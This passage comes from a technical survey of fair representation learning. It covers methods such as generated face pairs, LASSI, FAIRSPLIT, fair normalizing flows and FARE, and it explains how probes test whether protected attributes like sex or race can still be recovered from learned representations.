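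On UTKFace, they predicted gender and used ethnicity as the protected attribute, divided into Caucasian and everyone else. They made the training data increasingly unbalanced, until one group had four times as many men as women and the other had the reverse. Their method had the smallest gap at every level of imbalance, and its accuracy stayed close to that of the standard contrastive loss.

All these results are for a classifier that predicts the target the encoder was trained on. To examine Z itself, Park and colleagues plot the representations in two dimensions, where the images no longer separate by sex. Such a plot can easily miss information about sex that a classifier would find in the original 256 dimensions.

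### Generating the missing faces

Ramaswamy and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the training data. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a vector of random numbers into a realistic face. If hats and glasses often occur together in the real photographs, the generated faces will have the same correlation. To break it, they produce each face twice, once with glasses and once without:

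1. They train ordinary classifiers for the target and the protected attribute on real images.
2. They generate 10,000 faces, label them with these classifiers, and fit a linear boundary for each attribute in the space of random vectors.
3. For each new vector v, they calculate a partner v′ with the same target score and the opposite protected score.
4. They generate both faces and give both the target label predicted for the first one.
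5. They train a new classifier on the 162,770 real images and 160,000 generated pairs.

The partner is

v′ = v − 2 × [(w_g · v + b_g) / (1 − (w_g · w_t)²)] × (w_g − (w_g · w_t) × w_t)

where w_t and w_g are the directions, each of length one, in which the target and protected scores rise fastest, and b_g is a constant. The last bracket is the part of the protected direction that leaves the target score unchanged.

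A two-dimensional example shows why the correction matters. Let w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8), b_g = 0 and v = (1, 1), so the target score is 1 and the protected score is 1.4. Moving straight along w_g until the protected score is −1.4 gives (−0.68, −1.24). This makes the target score negative, so the edit removes the hat along with the glasses. The formula instead gives (1, −2.5), which also has a protected score of −1.4 but keeps the target score at 1.

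The corrected step is longer, 3.5 instead of 2.8. In general, its length is twice the protected score divided by √[1 − (w_g · w_t)²], which grows without limit as the two directions become parallel. For a pair like beard and Male, the partner would lie far from the vectors that the GAN can turn into faces.

The table shows the results with Male as the protected attribute. The last two columns give the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, in percentage points.

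| Type of target label | Average precision, ordinary | Average precision, with pairs | Difference, ordinary | Difference, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 66.3% | 65.2% | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Different standards for men and women | 78.6% | 77.8% | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| Consistent | 83.9% | 83.0% | 16.7 | 13.9 |

These improvements are modest, and the differences have margins of error of three to five points. But the improvements come from balance rather than the extra data. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added only the first face of each pair, the difference was larger than with no generated faces.

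Their method also had a smaller difference than adversarial training (16.7 points against 23.9) at almost the same precision. Compared with Wang and colleagues' separate outputs, the generated pairs did slightly better on attributes that are fairly evenly divided between men and women (6.0 points against 7.0) but much worse on the others (23.9 against 14.9). Long steps between the paired images probably explain part of this.

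A producer could share the balanced images instead of a representation, and a single GAN can generate them for any combination of target and protected attribute. Sharing images does not restrict the consumer, since they still show everyone's sex. The approach is easy to combine with others. When Park and colleagues trained FSCL+ on the enlarged dataset, its gap on Attractive fell from 6.5 to 4.2 points.

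### Treating similar faces alike

The methods so far compare groups. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) instead returns to Dwork and colleagues' idea of treating similar people similarly. Its method, LASSI, counts two faces as similar if they differ only along the direction of a protected attribute, such as skin tone, and then tries to prove that a classifier gives both the same answer.

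To define the direction, they use Glow, a generative model that can turn any photograph into a vector v and back again without loss. They average the vectors of faces with pale skin, do the same for faces without it, and subtract. The difference is the attribute vector a. The faces similar to v are then

v + t × a, for every t between −ε and ε

This is a straight line in Glow's space, although it corresponds to a complicated change in the pixels. The encoder R takes v as its input, and training minimises

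λ₁ × classification loss + λ₂ × max ‖R(v) − R(v′)‖ + λ₃ × rebuilding error

The middle term is the largest distance between the representation of v and that of any similar face v′. Training estimates this distance by trying random points on the line. The last term is optional and keeps Z useful for unknown tasks.

Random points cannot prove anything about the whole line, so the proof uses added noise:

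1. The producer encodes many noisy copies of v and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. This smoothed encoder comes with a distance d₁, and the representations of all similar faces lie within d₁ of the original's.
2. The consumer also adds noise to the representation and takes the classifier's most common answer. This smoothed classifier comes with a distance d₂ within which its answer cannot change.
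3. If d₁ is smaller than d₂, every face on the line receives the same answer.

Both distances hold with a probability that the parties choose, and so does the certificate. Each certificate covers one face and one classifier and takes up to six seconds to compute. Peychev and colleagues therefore tested only 312 images from CelebA and 343 from FairFace.

| Dataset and target | Attribute varied | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LASSI |
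|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, Smiling | Pale Skin | 86.3% | 85.9% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| CelebA, Smiling | Young | 86.3% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 98.8% |
| CelebA, Smiling | Pale Skin, Young and Blond Hair | 86.2% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| CelebA, Earrings | Heavy Makeup | 81.6% | 82.3% | 20.5% | 98.7% |
| FairFace, over or under 30 | Black | 69.0% | 72.0% | 5.7% | 95.0% |
| FairFace, all age bands | Black | 42.2% | 41.5% | 0.0% | 65.9% |

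LASSI usually reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it. A face without a certificate may still receive the same prediction at every point along the line, so the certified shares for ordinary training can understate its fairness. The shares also depend on how the attribute vector is calculated. With a vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary for Pale Skin, the certified share was 34.0% for ordinary training, 90.3% for training with extra generated faces, and 98.8% for LASSI.

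The representation also worked for tasks its producer had not planned for. Peychev and colleagues trained an encoder without any target label, then used it to predict seven labels. On every task, at least 87% of the faces received a certificate with a single protected attribute, and at least 80% did with three.

The main weakness is the definition of similarity. If people with pale skin in CelebA are more often women, a difference between averages will change gender as well as skin tone. Some faces that a person would call similar may also not lie on the line. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate about Glow's faces may not hold for real ones. They also did not vary the Male attribute because doing so could reinforce stereotypes, so their results do not cover the most common fairness test on CelebA.

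A certificate also does not limit the parity gap. A perfect smile detector would not change its prediction as a face is moved along the age direction, but it would still have a parity gap between age groups if young people smiled more often in the photographs.

### FairSplit

FAIRSPLIT, which Shkabrii and colleagues published in October 2026, goes back to dividing the representation, but it learns the size of each part during training. FFVAE instead reserves one number for each protected attribute in advance. FAIRSPLIT's encoder turns an image into m numbers, typically 512. A mask assigns each number to either the Fair Space or the Sensitive Space, and the classifier receives only the Fair Space.

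The loss has three parts. The first is the classifier's ordinary log-loss. The second is

λ_f × (spread around the class averages in the Fair Space) + λ_s × (spread around the group averages in the Sensitive Space)

where spread means the sum of squared distances. It makes people with the same target label similar in the Fair Space and people from the same protected group similar in the Sensitive Space. The third part is

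ρ_f × HSIC(Fair Space, S) − ρ_s × HSIC(Sensitive Space, S)

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures dependence and, like MMD, uses similarities between pairs of people. The first term reduces the information about S in the Fair Space, and the second increases it in the Sensitive Space.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the algorithm alternates between updating the network and updating the mask. For each dimension j, it calculates

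bⱼ = V_group / (V_class + V_group)

V_class is how much the dimension varies among people with the same target label, and V_group is how much it varies among people from the same protected group. If V_class is 2 and V_group is 6, bⱼ is 0.75, and the dimension goes to the Fair Space because it follows the target more closely than the group. If the values are reversed, bⱼ is 0.25 and the dimension goes to the Sensitive Space. The algorithm averages bⱼ over many batches before rounding it at 0.5.

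A dimension that varies with both the target and sex can still end up in the Fair Space, so the mask alone would not be enough. Shkabrii and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the parity gap between men and women on CelebA's Attractive label. Penalising dependence across the whole embedding, with no mask, reduced the gap from 52.8 points to 26.6. Adding the mask reduced it to 22.2, and adding the terms for the Sensitive Space reduced it to 18.3, with 334 of the 512 dimensions left in the Fair Space. Average precision was between 80.1% and 80.7% in all three cases, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the penalty, but dividing the embedding reduces the gap by another eight points with almost no further loss of precision.

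The method also handles more than two groups and classes. On UTKFace, with three age classes and three racial groups, the largest parity gap fell from 27.9 to 12.6 points. The F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, fell from 73.8% to 70.4%.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a bound for classifiers that take a weighted sum of the Fair Space:

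gap between average outputs ≤ c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC

Here d is the number of dimensions in the Fair Space, K is the number of classes, B is the largest weight in the classifier, and c grows as the smallest group shrinks. On trained models, the bound was 2.4 times the actual gap on CelebA and 5.5 times on UTKFace. The bound has the same limitation as the prototype method's penalty. The bound's version of HSIC measures only differences between group averages, and the gap on the left is between average outputs, not decisions. The training penalty uses a stronger version of HSIC, which is zero only if the Fair Space and S are independent.

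### Large pretrained models

Many consumers now fit a small classifier to embeddings, the outputs of a large pretrained network, instead of training an image encoder. A producer can retrain this network or leave it frozen and process its embeddings.

Shkabrii and colleagues retrained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to predict whether people in FairFace are at least 30. Gender was the protected attribute. The parity gap fell from 23.0 points to 9.5, and the equalized odds gap from 33.5 to 9.5. The model kept 97% of its average precision and 552 of its 768 dimensions. *FairNVT* (2026) also aims at fair classification with vision transformers, but by injecting noise.

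The experiments with the frozen approach used two versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A small network was trained on top of each model to predict High Cheekbones in CelebA, and its 256 outputs were divided into a Fair Space and a Sensitive Space. Everything was then fixed, and a new linear classifier was trained on the Fair Space to predict a different label, Young, without using gender. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

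| Frozen network | Method | Average precision | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer) | Ordinary | 96.5% | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| CLIP (transformer) | FAIRSPLIT | 93.1% | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Ordinary | 96.6% | 23.4 | 29.4 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | FAIRSPLIT | 93.6% | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 23.5 | 35.3 |
| DINOv2 | FAIRSPLIT | 90.9% | 9.1 | 7.1 |

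This is close to the situation a producer faces, because the representation was trained without the second classifier's task. Shkabrii and colleagues also chose the settings on one version of CLIP and reused them on the other two networks, so the result does not depend on tuning each network separately.

The two labels are a weak point. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed about High Cheekbones no more often than chance, and the Young label seems to follow different standards for men and women. If it does, a small equalized odds gap on Young means that the classifier reproduces those standards about equally well for both sexes. The parity gap, which does not depend on the labels, roughly halved on all three networks.

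The new classifier was linear, like the one in the bound. When Shkabrii and colleagues trained FAIRSPLIT with a non-linear classifier on Attractive, the parity gap was 23.1 points instead of 18.3, less than half of the 53.7 under ordinary training. But a non-linear probe could recover gender from the Fair Space, so a consumer who wanted to discriminate could still do so.

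## Whether the protected attribute can still be recovered

Producers and researchers can test a representation directly by training probes on it, instead of measuring the parity gap of one classifier.

### How to run the test

1. Finish training the encoder and freeze it.
2. Encode two separate sets of people.
3. Train a new model on the first set to predict S from Z.
4. Measure its balanced accuracy on the second set.
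5. Compare the result with chance and with a probe trained on the original records, X.

Comparing probe scores on Z and X matters because S may be hard to predict even from the raw data, in which case a low score on Z doesn't show that the encoder removed information about S. If a probe scores 0.90 on X and 0.70 on Z, the encoder has removed some of this information, but a consumer of Z could still produce a parity gap of 40 points.

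With faces, the probe's training and test sets must contain different people, not just different pictures. Otherwise the probe could recognise someone from its training set and output that person's label. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEMPER*, a study of face recognition, that a representation that identifies a person also identifies that person's gender, so they test probes only on people whose pictures the probes have not seen.

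Balanced accuracy matters here because ordinary accuracy can hide a large leak when one group is much larger than the other. In Madras and colleagues' example with a 5% minority, the most accurate probe always predicts the majority, yet someone using the representation could still produce a parity gap of 37 points.

Some studies report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random man than to a random woman, so 0.5 is chance and group sizes do not affect it. An AUC also implies a parity gap. If no cut-off on the probe's score gives a gap above G, the AUC is at most ½ + G − G²/2. Solving for G gives

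largest gap ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2 × AUC)

An AUC of 0.6 therefore guarantees that some cut-off produces a gap of at least 10 points, and an AUC of 0.75 guarantees 29.

Weak leaks are hard to detect with small test sets. With 150 test people in each group, a probe that guesses at random will have an accuracy between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples, so a leak that allows a gap of ten points could be missed. With 5,000 in each group, the range narrows to 0.49 to 0.51.

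### Why a failed probe proves little

A successful probe proves that Z contains information about S. A failed one shows only that this model, with this training data, did not find any. Öztürk and colleagues express the difference as an inequality that holds for every probe:

I(Z; S) ≥ H(S) − log-loss of the probe

H(S) is the uncertainty about the protected attribute S before seeing the representation Z, which is one bit for two equal groups. If a probe predicts S from Z with a log-loss of 0.9 bits, Z reveals at least 0.1 bits about S. A log-loss of one bit gives a lower bound of zero, so the leak could be anywhere from zero to one bit. The true leak exceeds the lower bound by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of S given Z and the probe's, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true probabilities.

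Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that probes can measure. For a family V of models, such as all linear classifiers, the usable information is

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

H_V(S | Z) is the lowest log-loss that any model in V can reach when predicting the protected attribute S from the representation Z, and H_V(S) is the lowest it can reach without Z. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two equals ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the difference can be much smaller. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the original text but is useless to a reader without the key.

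Processing the representation Z can never increase its mutual information with the protected attribute S, but it can make more of that information usable, as decryption does. Z can therefore pass a test with one family of probes even though a user could recover S by transforming Z or trying another family.

### The warning from text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg documented this problem in Twitter messages. They trained encoders for two harmless tasks, predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age, each divided into two groups of equal size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

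During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which suggested that the encoder had removed the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task | Protected attribute | Probe, no adversary in training | Probe, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
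| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information but left most of the gender and age signal. At 63.1% accuracy, a consumer of the representations could produce a parity gap of 26 points between the racial groups. The probe had no advantage over the adversary in size or data, but it probably benefited from training on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained against one that kept changing.

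They also checked whether the encoder had overfitted, removing the attribute from its training tweets but not from others. Probes tested on a held-out tenth of those training tweets still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute could be recovered from them too. For race and emojis, accuracy on 166,000 new tweets was 59.7%, higher than in the original test.

Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave the adversary more weight, and trained several adversaries at once. In the emoji task, using five adversaries reduced the leakage of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. When they made race and emojis strongly correlated, a probe predicted race with 60.6% accuracy after standard adversarial training and with 63.8% to 69.4% accuracy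 after training against larger adversaries.

The race labels make this a hard case because an algorithm inferred them partly from the words people used. The gender and age results do not have this problem. But text is very different from a census table with a dozen columns, so the finding still needed testing on tabular data.

### Changing the probe on tabular data

Xu and colleagues trained encoders on Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health against three kinds of adversary: a model that averages the groups of nearby training examples, a two-layer network, and a three-layer network. They then attacked every encoder with all three kinds.

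Each kind of attacker usually recovered the protected attribute least well from the encoder trained against it. One encoder spread the groups evenly enough to defeat the model that averages neighbours, but a two-layer network still predicted the attribute from its output with an AUC of 0.857. With two groups, an AUC that high means a classifier using that output could have a parity gap of at least 46 percentage points.

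Rescaling the representation can be enough to recover the protected attribute, without changing the kind of model. Gupta and colleagues tested Roy and Boddeti's entropy method and Jaiswal and co-authors' Adversarial Forgetting. The papers introducing these methods had reported near-perfect invariance on Adult with little loss of accuracy. A probe with the same architecture as the original adversary could not predict sex at all. After Gupta and colleagues applied standard scaling, which subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation, the same kind of probe predicted sex easily.

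Encoder B from the earlier comparison of penalties shows how this can happen. Its values for men and women differ by only 0.001, which barely affects the output of a network that starts with small weights. But if the two groups are the same size, standard scaling turns the values into −1 and +1, so a consumer could expose the attribute without meaning to. Gupta and colleagues also tried putting a similar scaling step, batch normalisation, inside the adversary during training, but it made little difference.

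The hidden information also affected predictions. The table shows Gupta and colleagues' combined scores for accuracy and parity on Adult with two other kinds of income classifier. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Score with logistic regression | Score with random forest |
|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.089 |
| Roy and Boddeti | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.025 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.221 | 0.231 |
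| Moyer and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.166 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.303 |

The three methods that rely on an adversary and give each person a fixed representation lost 39% to 73% of their score when the consumer switched to a random forest. The other three, which use random draws, lost at most 14%. One of these, Song and colleagues' method, also trains against an adversary, so an adversary alone does not explain the drop.

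### Eight methods on six datasets

Cerrato and colleagues tested the distinction between fixed and random representations on a much larger scale, with 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits by AutoML, software that searches automatically for a good model. They used Adult and German Credit with sex as the protected attribute, COMPAS with ethnicity, Bank Marketing with age, and the folktables income task for Alaska and for Hawaii with race. They chose those two states because AutoML predicted race there much better than a linear model did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

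For each method and dataset, they followed the same procedure:

1. Split the data 15 times into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing.
2. On each split, try 100 random settings with three-fold cross-validation and keep the one that best predicts Y.
3. Retrain the model at 11 values of γ, from 0 to 1. The loss is (1 − γ) times the prediction loss plus γ times the fairness loss.
4. Take the output of the second-to-last layer as Z.
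5. Let AutoML search for the best predictor of S on the training representations, then test it on the others.

This design produces 7,920 sets of representations, so the 110,000 AutoML fits average about 14 candidate probes per set. That is a more demanding test than the one or two probes in most papers. It also includes the kind of preprocessing that exposed the attribute in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

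| Method | How it hides S | Form of Z | Probe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Random zeros and ones | Near chance at high γ |
| DetBinaryMI | Same penalty | Fixed, coarsely rounded values | Near chance at high γ |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Decoder that receives S, and MMD | Random draws | Near chance at high γ |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | Bound on mutual information | Random draws | Near chance at high γ |
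| Debias Classifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Fixed continuous values | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD | Fixed continuous values | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| NVP | Moves group information into one number and deletes it | Fixed continuous values | Well above chance at many or all γ |
| Prototype method | Matches average probabilities | Fixed continuous values | Well above chance at many or all γ |

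Two comparisons help separate the effect of Z's form from other differences between methods. The Variational Fair Autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both use MMD, but only the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which samples Z randomly, brought recovery of the protected attribute close to chance. DetBinaryMI, which is BinaryMI without the randomness, also brought it close to chance, so coarse rounding can be enough without random sampling.

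The result for Zemel and colleagues' prototype method depends on the software. Cerrato and colleagues used the AIF360 library's version, which always returns the same continuous vector for a given person. They read the original paper as describing a random assignment to a single prototype. Someone who received only that prototype would learn far less. However, Zemel and colleagues used whole vectors in their own transfer experiment, so the test is relevant to how they used the method.

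The comparison also calls for caution because Cerrato and colleagues chose each model's settings at γ = 0, which gives no weight to hiding S. Other settings might have removed more of it. The deterministic methods also tended to predict Y more accurately, so the random and rounded representations may hide S partly because they contain less information overall.

### How a leaky representation can give fair predictions

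The methods differed much less in the fairness of their predictions, with most reaching similar combinations of accuracy and fairness on most datasets. Raising γ generally made predictions fairer. On COMPAS, the Debias Classifier did better than all the others, but AutoML could still recover ethnicity from its representation.

Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a small parity gap can come from a weak classifier, since a model that predicts Y badly also has a small gap when S and Y are correlated. In Adult, the base rates for the two sexes differ by 19.5 points. The table shows the size of the effect for income models with the same true and false positive rates for both sexes.

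| True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 93.8% | 16.6 |
| 40% | 2% | 84.1% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 1% | 80.1% | 3.7 |
| 0% | 0% | 76.1% | 0 |

None of these figures measures whether Z hides sex. They would be the same if Z contained the sex column and the income model ignored it. Even weak models look fairly accurate on Adult, so a reader could easily credit the encoder for a weak model's small gaps.

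### An impossibility theorem and its limits

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why deterministic networks keep information about S. They consider a network in which each layer computes

zᵢ = σ(Aᵢ × zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Aᵢ holds the layer's weights, bᵢ is a list of constants, and σ is an activation function that acts on each number separately. Some activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, are one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem states that with such a function every layer satisfies I(Z; S) = I(X; S), so the network removes nothing.

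The proof has four steps:

1. If every layer is one-to-one, Z identifies X, so the two have the same entropy: H(Z) = H(X).
2. For the same reason, Z and S together have the same entropy as X and S together: H(Z, S) = H(X, S).
3. Subtracting H(S) from both sides gives H(Z | S) = H(X | S).
4. Therefore I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = H(X) − H(X | S) = I(X; S).

The first step requires both the activation function and multiplication by the weights to be one-to-one. With continuous inputs, the multiplication can't be one-to-one if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. For example, a layer that adds two columns gives the same result for (1, 3) and (2, 2). A layer whose weights are all zero meets every condition in the theorem and gives everyone the same Z. Different records can therefore receive the same representation, although Cerrato and colleagues write that this never happens, even when a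 layer narrows.

Even a narrow layer usually keeps the different records in a finite dataset distinct, because it merges two records only if its weights exactly cancel the difference between them. For example, if it combines age and weekly hours, both whole numbers, as age + √2 × hours, no two different pairs give the same total. Trained weights will rarely cancel a difference exactly either. Census columns have a limited number of possible values, so the same holds for people outside the training data. A narrow tanh network trained on Adult therefore probably keeps all the information about sex, at least with unlimited numerical precision.

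Computers round numbers, so the network can merge records that the theorem treats as distinct. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, the sigmoids of 40 and 50 are both exactly 1. A 64 × 64 colour image takes up 98,304 bits, but a representation of 512 32-bit numbers takes up only 16,384, so no encoder can give every possible image its own representation. DetBinaryMI deliberately rounds its values coarsely. The theorem also does not apply to methods that use random draws, because the same record can produce different representations.

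The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not one-to-one, so the theorem does not cover it either. But when Cerrato and colleagues repeated their test of the Debias Classifier with ReLU, AutoML still recovered the protected attribute, and raising γ hardly helped. The theorem therefore cannot fully explain why that method leaks. Another difficulty, which they take from earlier work, is that mutual information between discrete variables changes only when records merge or separate. A small change to the weights usually does neither, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

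Z may also retain information that is hard to recover in practice. Suppose an encoder gives each person a random six-digit number, even for women and odd for men. With 30,000 training records, neighbouring numbers are about 30 apart, and a neighbour's sex does not predict a person's own. A probe that compares people with similar numbers would therefore score at chance, but a consumer who checked the last digit would identify everyone's sex correctly.

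A representation can also retain information about a protected attribute that doesn't help predict it for new people. If every record in a dataset is unique, a random serial number assigned to each record identifies the person and therefore the person's sex. By the theorem's standard, the serial number retains all the information about sex, but a probe trained on serial numbers could not predict the sex of anyone new. The probe results are therefore better evidence than the theorem that deterministic encoders leak, because they show that ordinary software can use the retained information to predict the attribute for new people.

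### Probes on face embeddings

Face recognition networks convert a photograph into an embedding that represents the person's identity. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (2025) found that the embeddings also reflect attributes that people can recognise, to a degree that varies by attribute and network.

Öztürk and colleagues measured how well probes recover gender and ethnicity from the embeddings of ArcFace, a widely studied face recognition method that was not trained to predict either attribute. They trained the probes on one face dataset and tested them on different people in others. With no attempt to remove the attributes, balanced accuracy was 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity, which had four groups and so a chance level of 25%. Removing gender from these embeddings is harder than removing it from a representation that only has to detect smiles,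 because the embeddings must still distinguish individuals.

The evaluation used four kinds of probe (a neural network, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector classifier) and reported the best result. The choice of probe mattered most for LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the protected attribute. With LEACE, logistic regression's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, while the neural network's went from 95.8% to 96.0%. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this situation more generally as high total information but little that a linear model can use.

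A neural network is not always the strongest probe. For one experimental encoder, the neural network scored 50.0% and logistic regression 50.8%, but the nearest-neighbour method scored 64.3%. Using only the first two would have suggested that the encoder had completely removed the protected attribute.

Öztürk and colleagues also found the gap that Elazar and Goldberg had seen in text. In one version of their method, the classifier used in training never exceeded 51.8%, while a later probe reached at least 62.2%. The design of this version partly explains the gap, because the training classifier received noisy samples and the probe received the averages without noise.

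Their most useful addition to the test is a control that does not use gender labels. They kept only the 22 directions, out of 512, in which the embeddings vary most. This reduced the best probe's accuracy on gender from 96.0% to 58.4%, but it also made recognition worse. When the system wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people, it correctly matched 82.3% of pairs showing the same person, down from 97.6%. A low probe score can therefore simply mean that Z contains less information of every kind. Over a wide range of probe scores, this control and a similar one matched or beat almost every setting of four published removal methods.

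TEMPER, the method proposed by Öztürk and colleagues, starts from the same reduction and then trains against a classifier. It kept 82.4% of correct matches while holding the best gender probe to 52.5%, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. But this result depends partly on which data the probes are trained on. When Öztürk and colleagues trained probes on half of the people in a test dataset and tested them on the other half, the probe score rose to 53.6% in one gender setting, above the 52.5% limit, and from 36.2% to 53.4% in one ethnicity setting. A consumer with labelled data from the same population as the producer's could therefore recover much more than a probe trained on a different dataset.

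## Guarantees that cover every downstream classifier

A producer who wants to limit the parity gap of every downstream classifier needs a certificate, because a probe's failure to predict S from Z does not show that S cannot be recovered from Z.

### What a usable certificate needs

No parity gap can exceed 2 × BA(h*) − 1, where h* is the best possible predictor of S from Z. This formula alone is not a certificate, because nobody can calculate h* for an ordinary neural network encoder. Jovanović and colleagues list five conditions that a limit must meet before a producer can rely on it:

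- It holds with high probability for the sample the producer actually has, not just on average over many possible samples.
- It allows for the sample being finite.
- It makes no assumptions about how the data is distributed.
- It covers every classifier that a consumer might train.
- Researchers have calculated it on real data and got a value below 1, the largest possible parity gap.

Most earlier work does not meet these conditions because its bounds either depend on quantities that researchers could only approximate, such as h* or mutual information, or hold for only some classifiers.

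The last condition is easy to meet, since a certificate of 0.9 would satisfy it. It is more useful to compare a certificate with the parity gap of a perfect predictor, which is 19.5 points on Adult. A certificate below that gap rules out a perfectly accurate income model, while one far above it allows gaps much larger than accuracy alone would produce.

### Fair normalizing flows

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, choose an encoder for which they can calculate h*. For any representation z, h* picks the group in which z is more common. Finding it therefore requires the density of Z in each group, which measures how common the values around a point are. An ordinary network can send many records to the same z, and adding up all their densities is not feasible. A normalizing flow is an invertible network, so each z comes from exactly one record x, and

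density at z = density at x / stretch

The stretch is the factor by which the encoder expands the space around x. For example, an encoder that doubles every value in a single column spreads people over twice the range, which halves the density.

The method trains one flow for men and another for women, so the producer needs to know S for everyone it encodes. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem that a one-to-one encoder removes no information about S does not apply, because two different records, one from a man and one from a woman, can map to the same z. Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with a two-column example. Half of one group is centred on (3, 3) and half on (−3, 3), while half of the other is centred on (−3, −3) and half on (3, −3). The target label is 1 when both columns have the same sign. Reversing both signs for the second group makes the two groups identical and keeps the label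 easy to predict. Adversarial training rarely found a representation this good in 100 attempts.

The largest possible parity gap does not give a smooth training signal, so training instead minimises the KL divergences between the two groups' distributions of Z, one in each direction. After training, the producer encodes a sample of people and counts how often h* predicts each group. With about 3,500 people from each group, the true gap is at most five percentage points above the estimate, at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to one point requires about 87,000 people from each group.

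For data made up entirely of categories, the best invertible encoder needs no training. It sorts the possible records by how common they are among men, does the same for women, and pairs records of equal rank. Suppose three kinds of record, A, B and C, make up 60%, 30% and 10% of men and 20%, 50% and 30% of women. On the original records, the largest possible gap between men and women is 40 points. Pairing men's A with women's B, men's B with women's C, and men's C with women's A reduces it to 10 points. Pairing by rank can match high earners with low earners, so a second version first divides the records by predicted label. The producer can mix the two versions at random.

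The table compares the method with three adversarial ones on Adult. The middle columns show how well trained adversaries predicted sex.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Adversary of the type used in training | Stronger adversary, or rescaled inputs | Calculated limit for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | None |
| Roy and Boddeti | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | None |
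| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | None |
| Fair normalizing flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

If balanced accuracy is at most 61.1%, the parity gap is at most 22 points, which is slightly more than a perfect income model would have. On Heritage Health, with age as the protected attribute, the method cut one classifier's parity gap from 39 to 8 points and reduced accuracy by 3.9 points.

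These limits hold only for the densities the producer starts with, and in practice the producer has to estimate them. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimated distribution is close enough to the true one, the limit rises only by a correspondingly small amount, but they acknowledge that it is often not feasible to calculate how close the estimates are. A certificate is supposed to replace tests against trained adversaries, yet their evidence that the limit holds for real people is that such adversaries stayed below it.

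Good density estimates also require simple data. On Adult, the experiments used only seven columns, all treated as categories, and left out age and working hours. On Heritage Health, dropping columns lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.1% before any fairness training.

### FARE

FARE, a method by Jovanović and colleagues, avoids density estimation by assigning each person to one of k cells and giving everyone in a cell the same representation Z. The producer can then estimate the best predictor of S by counting the men and women in each cell.

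A decision tree defines the cells. It repeatedly splits people by a column, for example into those over and under 40, and chooses the split that minimises

(1 − γ) × Gini(Y) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(S))

Gini is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in a cell with the value 1. It is zero when everyone has the same value and 0.5 when they are evenly split. The first term favours cells whose members have the same income label, and the second favours cells that mix men and women. The weight γ sets the balance between the two terms. A cell's representation is the median of each numerical column and the most common value of each categorical column. The tree does not need S for new people.

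To calculate the certificate, the producer rewrites the balanced accuracy of h* as a sum over cells:

BA(h*) = Σ (share of people in cell i) × max[mᵢ / 2m, wᵢ / 2w]

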